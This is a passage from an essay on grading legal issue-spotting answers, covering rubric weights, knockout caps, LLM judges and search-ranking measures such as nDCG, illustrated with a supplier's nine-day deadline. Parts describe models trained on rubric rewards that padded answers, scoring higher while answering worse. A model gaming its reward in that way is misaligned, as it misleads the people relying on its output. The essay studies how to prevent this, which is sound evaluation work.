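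All these remedies adjust the credit for material issues, so both exhaustive answers still score 1.00. Evaluators can also cap the whole score when the decisive issue is missing, which limits the credit for secondary issues too.

### How weights go wrong

Items should not get more weight just because they are easy to check, since reliability is different from importance. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) fairly points out that equal weights treat every criterion as equally reliable. But although a judge can confirm that an answer states the debt as $400,000 more easily than it can decide whether the answer has worked out the deadline properly, that does not make the debt figure more important.

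*Autorubric* (2026) compared two LLM judges' verdicts on 931 criteria for research reports. The judges agreed on 74% of verdicts for the least important criteria and about 81% for the rest, so importance and reliability were partly related. For the best of the three systems tested, however, agreement was especially low on the core criteria (Cohen's kappa of 0.31). Weighting criteria by agreement would therefore reduce the influence of those that matter most for comparing strong systems. It would be better to keep their weight and make the judging more reliable, for example by using several judges or more specific criteria.

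Too many issues can also end up in the top tier, because an expert who is worried about leaving something out has more reason to promote an issue than to demote one. If the supplier's experts promoted acceptance and set-off to ten points each, the score for Missed would rise from 0.50 to 0.69. If they promoted interest and costs too, every weight would be equal and Missed would again score higher than Focused.

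There seems to be no study of whether tiers grow as experts revise a rubric, but TREC's figures show that a top tier can hold most of the items. In 2024, NIST's assessors marked about 60% of their nuggets as vital, and GPT-4o marked 66% to 70% of the nuggets it wrote for the same topics. Fixing the total number of points or limiting the number of issues in the top tier prevents this kind of inflation.

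Finally, an evaluator might fit the weights to past grades, choosing the numbers that best reproduce a professor's marks. The weights would then reflect whatever happened to separate past answers rather than what the experts think should matter. If every past answer raised the time limit, that issue can't explain any difference in their grades, so the fitting procedure has no basis for giving it any weight. With a weight of zero for the time limit and the other weights unchanged, Missed would score 1.00 and Focused 0.80.

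Fitted weights can also reproduce the graders' biases. Nagl reports that grades rise with an answer's length and its use of legal jargon. Longer answers tend to include more minor issues, so a fitted formula could give those issues too much weight when the graders were actually rewarding length. Past grades are more useful for checking the weights than for setting them. When the grades and the weighted score rank two answers differently, the experts can read both answers and decide whether to change a weight, and they should record the reason if they do.

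## Capping the score when the decisive issue is missed

However heavily the experts weight the supplier's deadline, enough minor issues can outweigh it in a sum. A *knockout criterion* prevents this, because an answer that fails it cannot score above a fixed cap, whatever else it contains. If *s* is the weighted score and *c* is the cap, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer passes the knockout} \\ \min(s, c) & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

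A cap of 0.40 lowers Missed only slightly, from 0.50, because the time limit already carries half the weight. The cap matters more when the facts raise twenty minor issues instead of two. Missed then scores 0.74 and Focused 0.47 on weights alone. The cap lowers Missed to 0.40, below Focused, without changing any weight.

### Variants of the knockout

An evaluator can also give zero to an answer that fails the knockout, as the Medical Council of Canada does when a candidate selects something harmful to the patient. A milder option is a multiplier that reduces the score by a fixed proportion, such as half. Evaluators can also group related criteria and award the group's points only if the answer meets all of them. The strictest version, *all-pass* grading, requires an answer to meet every criterion in the rubric.

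The table applies each variant to the supplier's case, where merely mentioning the time limit is enough to pass the knockout. The grouped version puts the time limit, acceptance and set-off in one group, and interest and costs in another.

| Scheme | Focused | Complete | Exhaustive (either order) | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cap of 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
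| Multiplier of 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Zero | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Groups | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| All-pass | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A cap hides differences between answers that miss the decisive issue. An answer that covers only acceptance and set-off scores 0.40, the same as Missed, although Missed also covers interest and costs. With a multiplier, they score 0.20 and 0.25 respectively.

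If the scheme also deducts a point for each immaterial issue, the order of the deduction and the cap matters. Suppose Missed also contained two such issues. If the evaluator subtracts the points before applying the cap, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.40, which is the cap itself, so the two extra issues don't change the final score. If the evaluator applies the cap first, the score is 0.30.

### Why a cap alone encourages longer lists

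Both exhaustive answers still score 1.00 under every variant. A cap alone gives the writer more reason to list every issue, since any omitted issue might be the decisive one.

In the version of the case with twenty minor issues, worth 38 points in total, a writer has covered everything else and is deciding whether to add one more issue, which is either the decisive one or immaterial. Adding an immaterial issue lowers the score by one point.

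| Scheme | Gain if the issue is decisive | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Cap of 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Zero | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The cap more than halves the minimum probability at which listing the issue raises the expected score. This is reasonable for a possible deadline, but the same incentive applies to duress, mistake and every other issue in the textbook. Without a deduction, listing them all already raises the expected score, and the cap only increases the possible gain.

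### Requiring the answer to recognize what is decisive

The fix is a stricter knockout criterion. It can require the answer to identify the time limit as the most urgent issue, rather than just mention it, and to state that the supplier will lose its claim unless it sues within nine days.

Suppose Focused and Complete both do this, while the exhaustive answers give each of their twenty issues only one line. Focused and Complete keep their scores of 0.90 and 1.00, and both exhaustive answers fall to 0.40. The sorted one fails too, because putting an issue at the top of a list doesn't tell the supplier what will happen in nine days.

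Exhaustive now ties with Missed. This may be too harsh, because a supplier who reads all twenty lines could still notice the deadline. The evaluator can instead use two caps, such as 0.40 for an answer that never mentions the deadline and 0.60 for one that mentions it but doesn't present it as important.

A writer could try to get around the new criterion by calling all twenty issues potentially fatal, so the criterion should also fail an answer that gives the same warning about issues that don't deserve it. If an answer may name only one issue as decisive, a writer who picks at random from twenty has a 5% chance of being right. The consequence is even harder to guess, because it depends on a date in the facts.

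The cap penalizes an answer for missing the decisive issue, but not for including immaterial ones. Complete loses nothing for its two minor issues, and an answer with fifteen immaterial issues and a clear warning about the deadline still scores 1.00. The scheme therefore also needs a deduction or a precision term.

### Judgments that an LLM judge passed and the examiners failed

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model) on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have 120 minutes to draft a judgment on a set of facts, for up to 100 points. The researchers did not know the case in advance and submitted each model's output from a single run, uncorrected.

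The official examining committee graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using eight criteria that the researchers took from the committee's documents. Legal provisions and factual analysis were worth 30 points each, the construction of the judgment 20, the wording of the ruling 10, and language and style 10 in total, and none of the criteria capped the score.

Nagl reports that GPT-4o gave the three drafts between 85 and 90 points, even though it had the correct legal analysis. The committee failed all three, with scores from 8 to 37, because of *cardinal errors*, which are serious enough to fail a script on their own.

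The lack of knockouts can explain only part of this gap. A draft could earn 40 points for its structure, the wording of its ruling and its language, but it would still need 45 of the remaining 60 to reach 85, so GPT-4o must have given substantial credit for the legal and factual analysis too. A knockout would have helped only if GPT-4o had noticed the errors, and nobody tested whether it did.

The study covers three drafts for one case, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The committee also graded the drafts after the human candidates had finished, so its members probably knew they were reading a model's work. But the difference is so large that it would be unwise to let a single LLM judge decide whether an answer contains a fatal error.

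The Chamber's procedure has a decisive issue much like the supplier's. The Chamber can reject a late appeal without considering its merits. In a test set of 101 past cases, only about 4% of the appeals were late. A model that never checked the date would be right on this point about 96% of the time, and its average score would barely drop. This is a good reason to report failed knockouts separately.

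### Which errors should fail a script on their own?

German law examiners disagree about whether to cap the score when a script misses the decisive issue. Nagl reports a recommendation in the literature that examiners define cardinal errors in the grading sheet before they start, and either deduct points for them or give a lower grade than the points would produce. A script can make up for deducted points with strong work elsewhere, but the lower grade works like a cap.

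Defining the errors in advance makes it easier for an examiner to treat every script alike, as German law requires. However, examiners may depart from a point scheme, and they may not set the pass standard rigidly, without regard to average results. If nearly every candidate makes the same supposedly fatal error, the question may have been unclear or too hard. Imposing a deduction is itself a grading decision, so the examiner needs a reason for it.

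The protection for defensible solutions also limits what a knockout can require. Suppose a writer argues, with good reasons, that a court would not enforce the one-year limit in the supplier's contract, but still tells the supplier to sue within nine days in case the court disagrees. That answer should pass, but a knockout that required the conclusion "the clause is valid" would fail it. Under the rule against counting an error twice, an examiner also should not apply a second knockout to a mistake that only follows from the first.

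### Caps that depend on the failure

A cap can also apply to part of the score, as in *LegalScope*, where different failures trigger different caps. Models argue an assigned side of an issue from a Chinese court case. The judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 4, one for the relevance of its legal citations, one for keeping to the assigned side, facts and instructions, and one for the validity of its argument. The final score is the average of the three, converted to a 100-point scale.

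| Failure | Effect | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Cites no legal authority | Citations score 0, instructions at most 2 | 50 |
| Argues the wrong side | Instructions score 0, argument at most 2 | 50 |
| Seriously fabricates something | Instructions score at most 1 | 75 |

These caps replaced a stricter version that penalized ordinary omissions too heavily. On 200 answers, the stricter version's scores averaged 56.3, while a practising lawyer's averaged 75.5. With the new caps, the average was 71.3.

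The caps can match the lawyer's average and still score individual answers incorrectly. On 280 answers, the automatic scores correlated at only 0.31 with the mean scores of two lawyers. When the judge graded the same answers five times, its instructions scores differed by more than one point on about a quarter of them, compared with 0.5% for citations and for arguments. All three failures in the table affect the instructions score, so changing one finding, such as whether the answer argued the wrong side, can probably move that score by several points.

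The cap for fabrication also seems high for legal advice. An answer with a serious fabrication can still score 75, and it could badly mislead a client who relied on it.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether grouping criteria stops a model in training from neglecting critical criteria in favor of easy ones. Its method, ProRubric, starts with the 20 to 30 criteria written for a medical question. A language model sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, for example that the response delays urgent care. A response earns a group's points only if it meets the whole description and avoids the failure.

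Grouping changes how much each criterion is worth to the writer. If *v* is the group's share of the total weight and the writer meets each criterion *j* independently with probability *p*, then the value of improving on criterion *i* is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{score}]}{\partial p_i} = v \prod_{j \neq i} p_j,$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose the supplier's rubric has a group worth half the points, which requires the answer to name the time limit, work out the date and tell the supplier to sue before it. If a writer has no chance of working out the date, naming the time limit is worth nothing. If the writer is certain to meet the other two criteria, naming it is worth the full half.

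The researchers trained the same small model with several versions of the reward. An LLM judge then scored the results on criteria written by physicians and on ordinary rubric coverage.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
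| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria did not help, even though this version also removed the credit for formatting and duplicate criteria. Grouping did help, and the reason seems to be that the judge considered related criteria together instead of having them added up one by one. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be the reason, because partial credit within each group worked about as well. So did asking the judge for one overall score after it had read the whole checklist.

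With each of these rewards, the trained model still scored lower than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Points still add up across groups, and ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Two LLM judges that compared the responses without a rubric gave conflicting results. One picked ProRubric in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while the other picked the untrained model in 80%.

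The researchers also repeated their earlier experiment of editing answers to see how the reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric, a large improvement on the weighted sum, which had slightly raised it. But deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 under the weighted sum. Many of the unedited answers may already have been failing the relevant group, in which case the deletion could lower their reward only slightly. For a decisive legal issue, an explicit knockout is therefore safer than relying on a group to penalize the omission.

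The wording of the groups mattered more in science, where many criteria ask for a derivation. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points there, while ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5. Wording may also matter more for criteria that require legal analysis, but the paper has no legal experiments.

### When every criterion must pass

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark uses all-pass grading. Each task gives an AI system a client's documents and a short instruction, like one a partner would give a junior lawyer. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of the ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful. A missed risk could change the economics of the deal, force the lawyers to redo the analysis, or surface after the deal has closed.

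The standard is extremely demanding. Their sample task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. If a model meets each criterion with 95% probability, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is

$$0.95^{57} \approx 0.05.$$

It would need to be 98.8% reliable on each criterion to pass the task half the time.

The latest results show the same gap. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on November 19, tested 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey has kept private.

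| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports an earlier test in July that used different software and a different judge, so the scores are not comparable. In that test, the best model met 93.6% of the criteria but passed 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models passed none.

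The best model in November passed more tasks than it would have if its errors were independent. Harvey's public tasks average about 60 criteria, and a model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 10% of such tasks. The failures are probably concentrated in the harder tasks, so more of the other tasks have no failures.

All-pass grading gives a good estimate of how often a lawyer could use the work without fixing anything the rubric covers, but it reveals little about the quality of the work that fails. The rubrics include formatting choices as well as risks, so a report with one formatting error gets the same zero as a report that misses the largest risk in the deal. Harvey's argument about missing risks supports failing a report for missing any of the nine issues in the sample task, but not for missing any one of the 57 criteria. A model with a 95% chance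 of finding each issue would find all nine about 63% of the time.

In the supplier's case, all-pass grading produces a poor ranking. Exhaustive passes because it mentions all five issues, while Focused fails because it leaves out interest and costs. A criterion that forbids immaterial issues would fail both exhaustive answers, but it would also fail Complete if that answer mentioned duress in one line.

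### How knockouts go wrong

Errors by the judge are the most obvious danger. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that answers meet, a report that meets all 57 criteria has only a 56% chance of passing under all-pass grading. Errors in the rubric are just as damaging. Vals AI notes that Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no model could have met them. Each one made its task impossible to pass, whereas one bad criterion out of 57 would have lowered an unweighted coverage score by less than two percentage points.

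A single knockout is much safer, but if the judge wrongly decides that Complete missed the deadline, Complete's score still falls from 1.00 to 0.40. If this happens 5% of the time, a majority vote of three judgements would reduce the rate to about 0.7%, as long as their errors are independent. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. A judge can also err in the other direction and pass an answer that only mentions the deadline, which the knockout is meant to catch.

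Experts may disagree about which issue is decisive. If a majority vote sets the knockout, an answer could be severely penalized for missing an issue that some of the experts don't consider decisive. When the experts remain split, a large weight is better than a knockout because the score changes less if the majority is wrong.

Some tasks have no decisive issue. Suppose the supplier had eleven months left to sue instead of nine days. The time limit would still be worth mentioning, but acceptance and set-off could each decide the case, and neither would be clearly more important. Adding a knockout here would make scores depend on an arbitrary choice between them. A task can have several knockouts, but if it has three, each with a 5% chance of a wrong rejection, a perfect answer has a 14% chance of failing at least one.

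Sudden jumps in the score also give a model little to learn from during training. In the ProRubric experiment with a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses sampled for the same prompt had the same reward for every response. The training method relies on differences in reward within a set, so those sets contributed nothing. A cap causes a milder version of this problem, because a model that keeps missing the deadline gets no extra reward for improving the rest of its answer once it has reached 0.40. A multiplier or partial credit suits training better.

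### Choosing and checking a knockout

The procedure below is meant to limit these risks. The test answers in step 4 and the quotation check in step 5 are adapted from safeguards that Nagl proposes for grading law exams with an LLM judge.

1. Before anyone reads the answers, ask at least two experts, separately, whether a client who relied on an otherwise excellent answer without this issue could suffer serious harm. Make the issue a knockout only if they all say yes.
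2. Write down what the answer must say about the issue, its consequence and the next step. List the defensible alternatives that should also pass.
3. Set the cap below the score of the weakest answer that the experts would accept. With twenty minor issues, Focused scores 0.47, so a cap of 0.40 keeps Missed below it but a cap of 0.50 would not.
4. Test the judge on edited versions of a good answer. Deleting the deadline, reducing it to a bare mention or calling every issue decisive should fail the knockout. A paraphrase or a defensible alternative should pass.
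5. Have the judge decide the knockout separately from the other criteria, several times, and quote the passage that earns a pass. Software can confirm that the passage exists, but not that it means what the judge thinks it means.
6. Have a person read every answer that fails, because there is no passage to quote when an issue is missing. The same person should read a sample of the passes and every answer on which the judge's decisions differed.
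7. If this review reveals a mistake in the criterion, correct it and rescore every answer.
8. Publish the score with and without the cap, along with the number of answers that failed the knockout.

Human review of a knockout can take little work, because there is only one decision to check per answer. Checking every criterion would take far more. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human grading.

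## Rewarding answers that put the decisive issue first

Deductions, weights and caps mostly ignore the order of an answer's issues. Exhaustive mentions the supplier's deadline twelfth and its sorted version mentions it first, but almost every scheme so far has given them the same score. Search engines face a similar problem, because a useful page on the tenth screen of results is almost as bad as no page. Researchers who evaluate search have therefore developed measures that give more credit to items near the top of a list.

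### Five measures and the readers they assume

*Reciprocal rank* is the simplest. If the first relevant item is in position *r*, then

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{r}.$$

*Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (2023) credits the measure to Kantor and Voorhees, who proposed it in 1997 to model an impatient searcher scanning for a single item. Nothing after that item affects the score. If any material issue counts as relevant, Missed gets a perfect 1.00 for opening with acceptance, so for legal advice only the decisive issue should count as relevant.

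*Precision at k* is the share of the first *k* places that hold relevant items. With *m* equal to 1 for a material issue and 0 for anything else,

$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i.$$

This assumes the reader looks at exactly *k* items and doesn't care about their order. A fixed *k* suits some tasks better than others, so *Gotta catch 'em all! Towards File Localisation from Issues at Large* (2025), a paper on finding the files behind software bugs, also reports *R-precision*, which sets *k* to the number of true items in each case.

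*Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) takes account of both importance and position. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002), reasoned that readers are less likely to examine an item the further down it is, because of the time and effort involved and because of what they have already learned. Each item has a *gain*, which here is the weight the experts gave the issue, and the usual modern formula divides it by a logarithm of its position:

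$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the ideal list}}.$$

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives an issue in first place full credit, one in third place half, and one in twelfth place 27%. Dividing an answer's DCG by that of the ideal list gives the normalized form, nDCG, which makes scores comparable between tasks. The ideal list contains every material issue in order of weight and nothing else.

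*Rank-biased precision* (RBP) comes from Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. Their reader always looks at the first item and then continues from each item to the next with a fixed probability *p*, called the persistence. With gains between 0 and 1,

$$\text{RBP} = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,p^{\,i-1}.$$

A reader with a persistence of 0.8 looks at five items on average and has a 9% chance of reaching the twelfth.

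DCG and RBP both give an item the same credit whatever comes before it. *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009) criticizes DCG for this and assumes instead that readers stop once an item has satisfied them. If the item in position *i* satisfies a reader with probability *s*, then *expected reciprocal rank* (ERR) is

$$\text{ERR} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i}\, s_i \prod_{j<i} (1-s_j).$$

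ERR agreed with clicks in a commercial search engine's logs better than other measures did. But someone looking for a web page can stop at the first good one, while the supplier still needs advice on acceptance and set-off after dealing with the deadline.

The table shows the scores for the supplier's five answers. RBP uses a persistence of 0.8 and divides the experts' weights by ten. ERR divides the weights by twenty to get the probability that an issue satisfies the reader. In precision at 5, an empty place counts as a failure.

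| Answer | Reciprocal rank of the time limit | Precision at 5 | nDCG | RBP | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Exhaustive | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Missed | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Precision at 5 ranks Missed above Focused, just as the plain count did. Reciprocal rank rewards putting the deadline first but ignores everything else. ERR gives almost no credit for completeness, since it assumes most readers stop before they reach interest and costs. RBP ranks the answers well, but even a perfect answer scores only 0.33 here, so its scores are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of issues. nDCG seems the best starting point for legal issues.

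Every measure separates Exhaustive from its sorted version, which is what the supplier would want. None of them separates the sorted version from Complete.

### How steep should the discount be?

nDCG scores Exhaustive below Missed, 0.43 to 0.49, so it treats a deadline in twelfth place as slightly worse than no deadline at all (given how the other issues are placed). That depends on an assumption about the reader. Raising the persistence in RBP from 0.8 to 0.95, which gives a 57% chance of reaching the twelfth item, puts Exhaustive ahead of Missed.

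The original version of DCG makes the assumption easier to adjust. Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided each gain by the logarithm of its position, rather than its position plus one, and applied no discount to positions below the base of the logarithm. They suggested a larger base for more patient readers. With a base of 10, the first ten positions all get full credit, and Exhaustive scores 0.95. Changing the base in the modern formula doesn't affect nDCG, because it multiplies the answer's DCG and the ideal DCG by the same factor.

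The original version with a base of 2 is less suited to legal advice because it gives full credit to both of the first two positions. An answer that puts acceptance first and the deadline second therefore loses no points. With the modern formula, making that swap in Complete lowers its score to 0.86.

None of these discounts is based on observing how people read legal advice. A client who has paid for a two-page memo will probably read all of it, while a partner checking the twentieth memo of the day may not. An evaluator who wants a particular trade-off can test discounts on a few constructed answers before choosing one.

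Evaluators should also check how their software calculates gains. Many versions of nDCG replace a gain *g* with 2 to the power *g*, minus 1. This may suit relevance grades from 0 to 3, but it would change the experts' ten-to-one ratio between the time limit and interest to 1,023 to one.

### Why padding at the end is free

Suppose a writer has listed *n* issues and is considering one more, which has a probability *p* of being material with weight *w*. If an immaterial issue has a negative gain of *c*, adding the issue at the end changes the expected DCG by

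$$\frac{p\,w-(1-p)\,c}{\log_2(n+2)}.$$

The discount makes the change in score smaller but doesn't affect its sign, so the break-even probability is the same as for a deduction that ignores order. Unless padding has a negative gain, adding it at the end doesn't lower the score.

The measure does give the writer a reason to sort issues by expected gain, because moving an issue ahead of a neighbour with a lower expected gain always raises the expected DCG. If gains cannot be negative, an issue with a 10% chance of being decisive and earning ten points has the same expected gain as a minor issue certain to earn one, so the two should rank equally. This incentive is sensible, but it affects only the order of the list, not its length.

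The most common adjustment is a cut-off, which ignores everything after the first *k* issues. The alternative is to give each immaterial issue a gain of −1.

| Answer | nDCG | Cut-off after five | Gain of −1 for immaterial issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exhaustive | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Missed | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

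As before, grading only the first five issues lowers the score of the unsorted list but not the sorted one. The negative gain lowers the sorted list's score to 0.73, below Focused but well above Missed. A one-point deduction that ignored order gave both exhaustive answers 0.25. Here the sorted list gets credit for showing the supplier the deadline first.

### A marker for where the list ends

Liu, Moffat and colleagues (2016), in *Quit While Ahead*, penalize a long tail differently, by adding an imaginary entry after the last item to mark where the list stops. The entry's gain is the share of the available gain that the list has already collected. A writer who has found everything therefore scores best by stopping immediately, because the entry is worth less the further down the list it appears.

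If all five material issues count equally, nDCG with this marker gives Complete 1.00 and the sorted list 0.96, so fifteen immaterial issues lower the score by only 0.04. The same method applied to RBP, with a persistence of 0.8, is much stricter, giving the sorted list 0.68. When Liu and colleagues rescored 47 question-answering systems from a 2001 competition, the marker hardly changed their ranking under nDCG (Kendall's tau of 0.96), although most of the systems' lists had not been cut short.

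Unequal weights cause a more serious problem. Carmel, Cohen and colleagues point out in *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents* (2022) that a system may gain by dropping low-value items to bring the marker forward. This happens in the supplier's case, where the RBP version with the experts' weights gives Focused 0.78 and Complete 0.66 because Focused stops two places earlier. The method would therefore penalize Complete for including interest and costs, which a sound design should not do.

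### Making negative gains work

nDCG was not designed for negative gains. Carmel and colleagues note that scores can then fall below zero, or rise above one when the ideal list also has a negative total. They needed negative gains because they were evaluating searches that should leave some results out altogether, such as spam reviews. Their solution is to rescale the score so that the worst possible list gets 0 and the ideal list gets 1:

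$$\text{nDCG}_f = \frac{\text{DCG}-\text{DCG}_{\text{worst}}}{\text{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}-\text{DCG}_{\text{worst}}}.$$

The worst list contains all the unwanted items, worst first, and none of the good ones. In the supplier's case, that would be the fifteen immaterial issues. Measured against that list, Sorted scores 0.81, Missed 0.63 and Exhaustive 0.34, but even a blank page scores 0.28. Carmel and colleagues treat the blank page's score as a useful benchmark because any list with a lower score does more harm than good.

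Scaling scores against the worst possible answer works for a search engine because its results come from a fixed collection. A legal writer can always invent another immaterial issue, so there is no worst possible answer, and the evaluator would have to set an arbitrary limit. For issue-spotting, keeping the ordinary ratio and setting negative scores to zero is simpler, and a blank page then correctly scores zero.

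An evaluator can also enter negative gains and see no effect. According to *The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (2020), widely used nDCG software changes negative labels to zero. The sorted list would then score 1.00 even though the evaluator had entered −1 for every immaterial issue. Scoring a padded list before using the software on real answers would catch this.

### What happens to a long list of true issues?

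In the version of the case with twenty minor issues instead of two, a complete answer has 23 issues, all material. The table compares this answer with one that gives only its first five issues, and with Focused and Missed. Missed covers everything except the time limit.

| Answer | Weights only | nDCG | nDCG, cut-off after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 issues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First five | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
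| Focused | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Missed | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Without a cut-off, the long answer keeps a clear advantage over the short ones. A gain of −1 for immaterial issues has no effect here because there are none. With the cut-off, an answer can leave out eighteen true issues and still get full marks. This gives the writer no reason to be thorough, though it doesn't penalize the longer answer. It is better to set the cut-off separately for each task. *LinkRank* (2026) does this when it ranks code changes that might belong to a software bug report, setting the cut-off *k* to the number that actually belong.

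The discount also limits how far minor issues can make up for a missing deadline, because each further minor issue appears lower down and counts for less. With nDCG, Missed overtakes Focused only once the facts raise 31 minor issues, compared with eleven with weights alone. The discount helps, but it doesn't replace a knockout, because enough minor issues can still outweigh the deadline.

Adding a true issue can lower nDCG unless it goes at the end. If Focused opened with the interest claim, its score would fall from 0.95 to 0.72, because the three important issues would each move down a place. A client would want the interest claim included, but not first. The penalty is deliberate, although it is rather large for one misplaced sentence.

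Mistakes in the reference list do more damage when they affect issues near the top of an answer. Suppose Complete puts the overlooked clause about which court must hear disputes second, after the deadline. If the unlisted clause has a gain of zero, Complete scores 0.94, just below Focused. If the gain is −1, Complete scores 0.90, compared with 0.98 if the clause came last. Negative gains, like deductions, should therefore apply only to issues the experts have rejected, and the experts should start by reviewing unlisted issues that appear high in an answer.

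### Getting a ranking out of prose

These measures need a ranked list, and legal advice usually comes in paragraphs. There are several ways to get from one to the other.

The easiest way to get a ranking is to ask for an ordered list. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) required models to give ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with exactly one disease per entry and no free-text descriptions. A legal version could ask for one issue per entry, most important first. This gives a clear ranking, but it changes what the test measures, as does telling the model how many issues to list.

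To test the memo itself, an LLM judge can find the first passage that properly raises each issue, and software can sort those passages by position. A sentence like "We do not consider limitation here" mentions the deadline but shouldn't count as raising it. A memo with a good summary at the top then gets full credit for order even if the detailed analysis follows another sequence, which matches how most people read a memo.

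The judge could instead look for explicit statements of priority. If an answer discusses acceptance first but says "the most urgent point is the nine-day deadline, discussed below," the supplier still knows to deal with the deadline first. Such statements should override the order in which the issues appear, unless the answer makes them about every issue.

The length of the discussion is the least reliable sign of an issue's importance. The deadline takes two sentences to explain, while the dispute over acceptance might take two pages because the evidence is complicated. Ranking issues by word count would put acceptance first and reward padding.

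The judge needs clear rules for assigning the rank. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), the judge first checks whether the model's main diagnosis matches the correct one. If it does, the rank is first. Otherwise the judge searches the list of alternatives and reports the position of the first match, from second to fifth, or none. Synonyms count as matches, but an overly broad main diagnosis does not, so "uveitis" fails when the correct answer is a specific form of it. In the supplier's case, "there may be procedural problems" should fail for the same reason.

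Matching errors lower the score more when position counts. Xie and colleagues' judge first pairs each issue in the answer with the most similar issue on the experts' list, then checks whether the two are the same. They found that it was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage and 85.2% in the second. If the judge fails to recognize the time limit at the top of Complete, weighted coverage falls from 1.00 to 0.50, while nDCG falls to 0.35. A person should check the match for the decisive issue whenever the judge marks that issue as missing or low in the answer.

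### Ties, merged issues and repeats

Acceptance and set-off have the same weight, so an answer can put either one first without changing its nDCG. The experts' ties therefore need no special rule.

If an answer ties two issues, for example by saying that the deadline and acceptance are equally urgent, the fairest treatment is to give each the average discount for the places they occupy, here the first two. Complete would then score 0.93, halfway between its scores with the two issues in the right order and in the wrong order. Under the same rule, an answer that calls all twenty issues equally important scores 0.46, the average score for listing them in random order. Exhaustive's actual order scores 0.43, slightly worse than random.

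Merged issues can push nDCG above its intended maximum of 1. If an answer puts acceptance and set-off under one heading, "the customer's defences", and the judge gives both issues credit for second place, interest and costs each move up and nDCG comes to 1.04. Each issue should therefore take up its own place, even when several share a heading. The experts also need to decide when a heading is too broad to earn a rank. They could use a scale like the one in *From Judgments to Issues*, where annotators rated each extracted issue from 1 to 5 for generality and gave the best mark to the level of detail that a legal expert would expect in a search result.

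A repeated issue should receive gain only at its first mention. In a ranked list, the repeat takes up a place, so it should count as an entry with no gain. In a memo, the judge should ignore the repeat, as the judge does when counting issues for precision.

### When another order is right

Writers sometimes have good reasons not to start with the most important issue. A court normally has to decide whether it has jurisdiction before it considers the merits, so a brief may deal with jurisdiction first even when nobody seriously disputes it. A statement of facts usually follows the order of events. Statutes often set requirements that build on one another, as in the copyright case from Shi and colleagues' benchmark.

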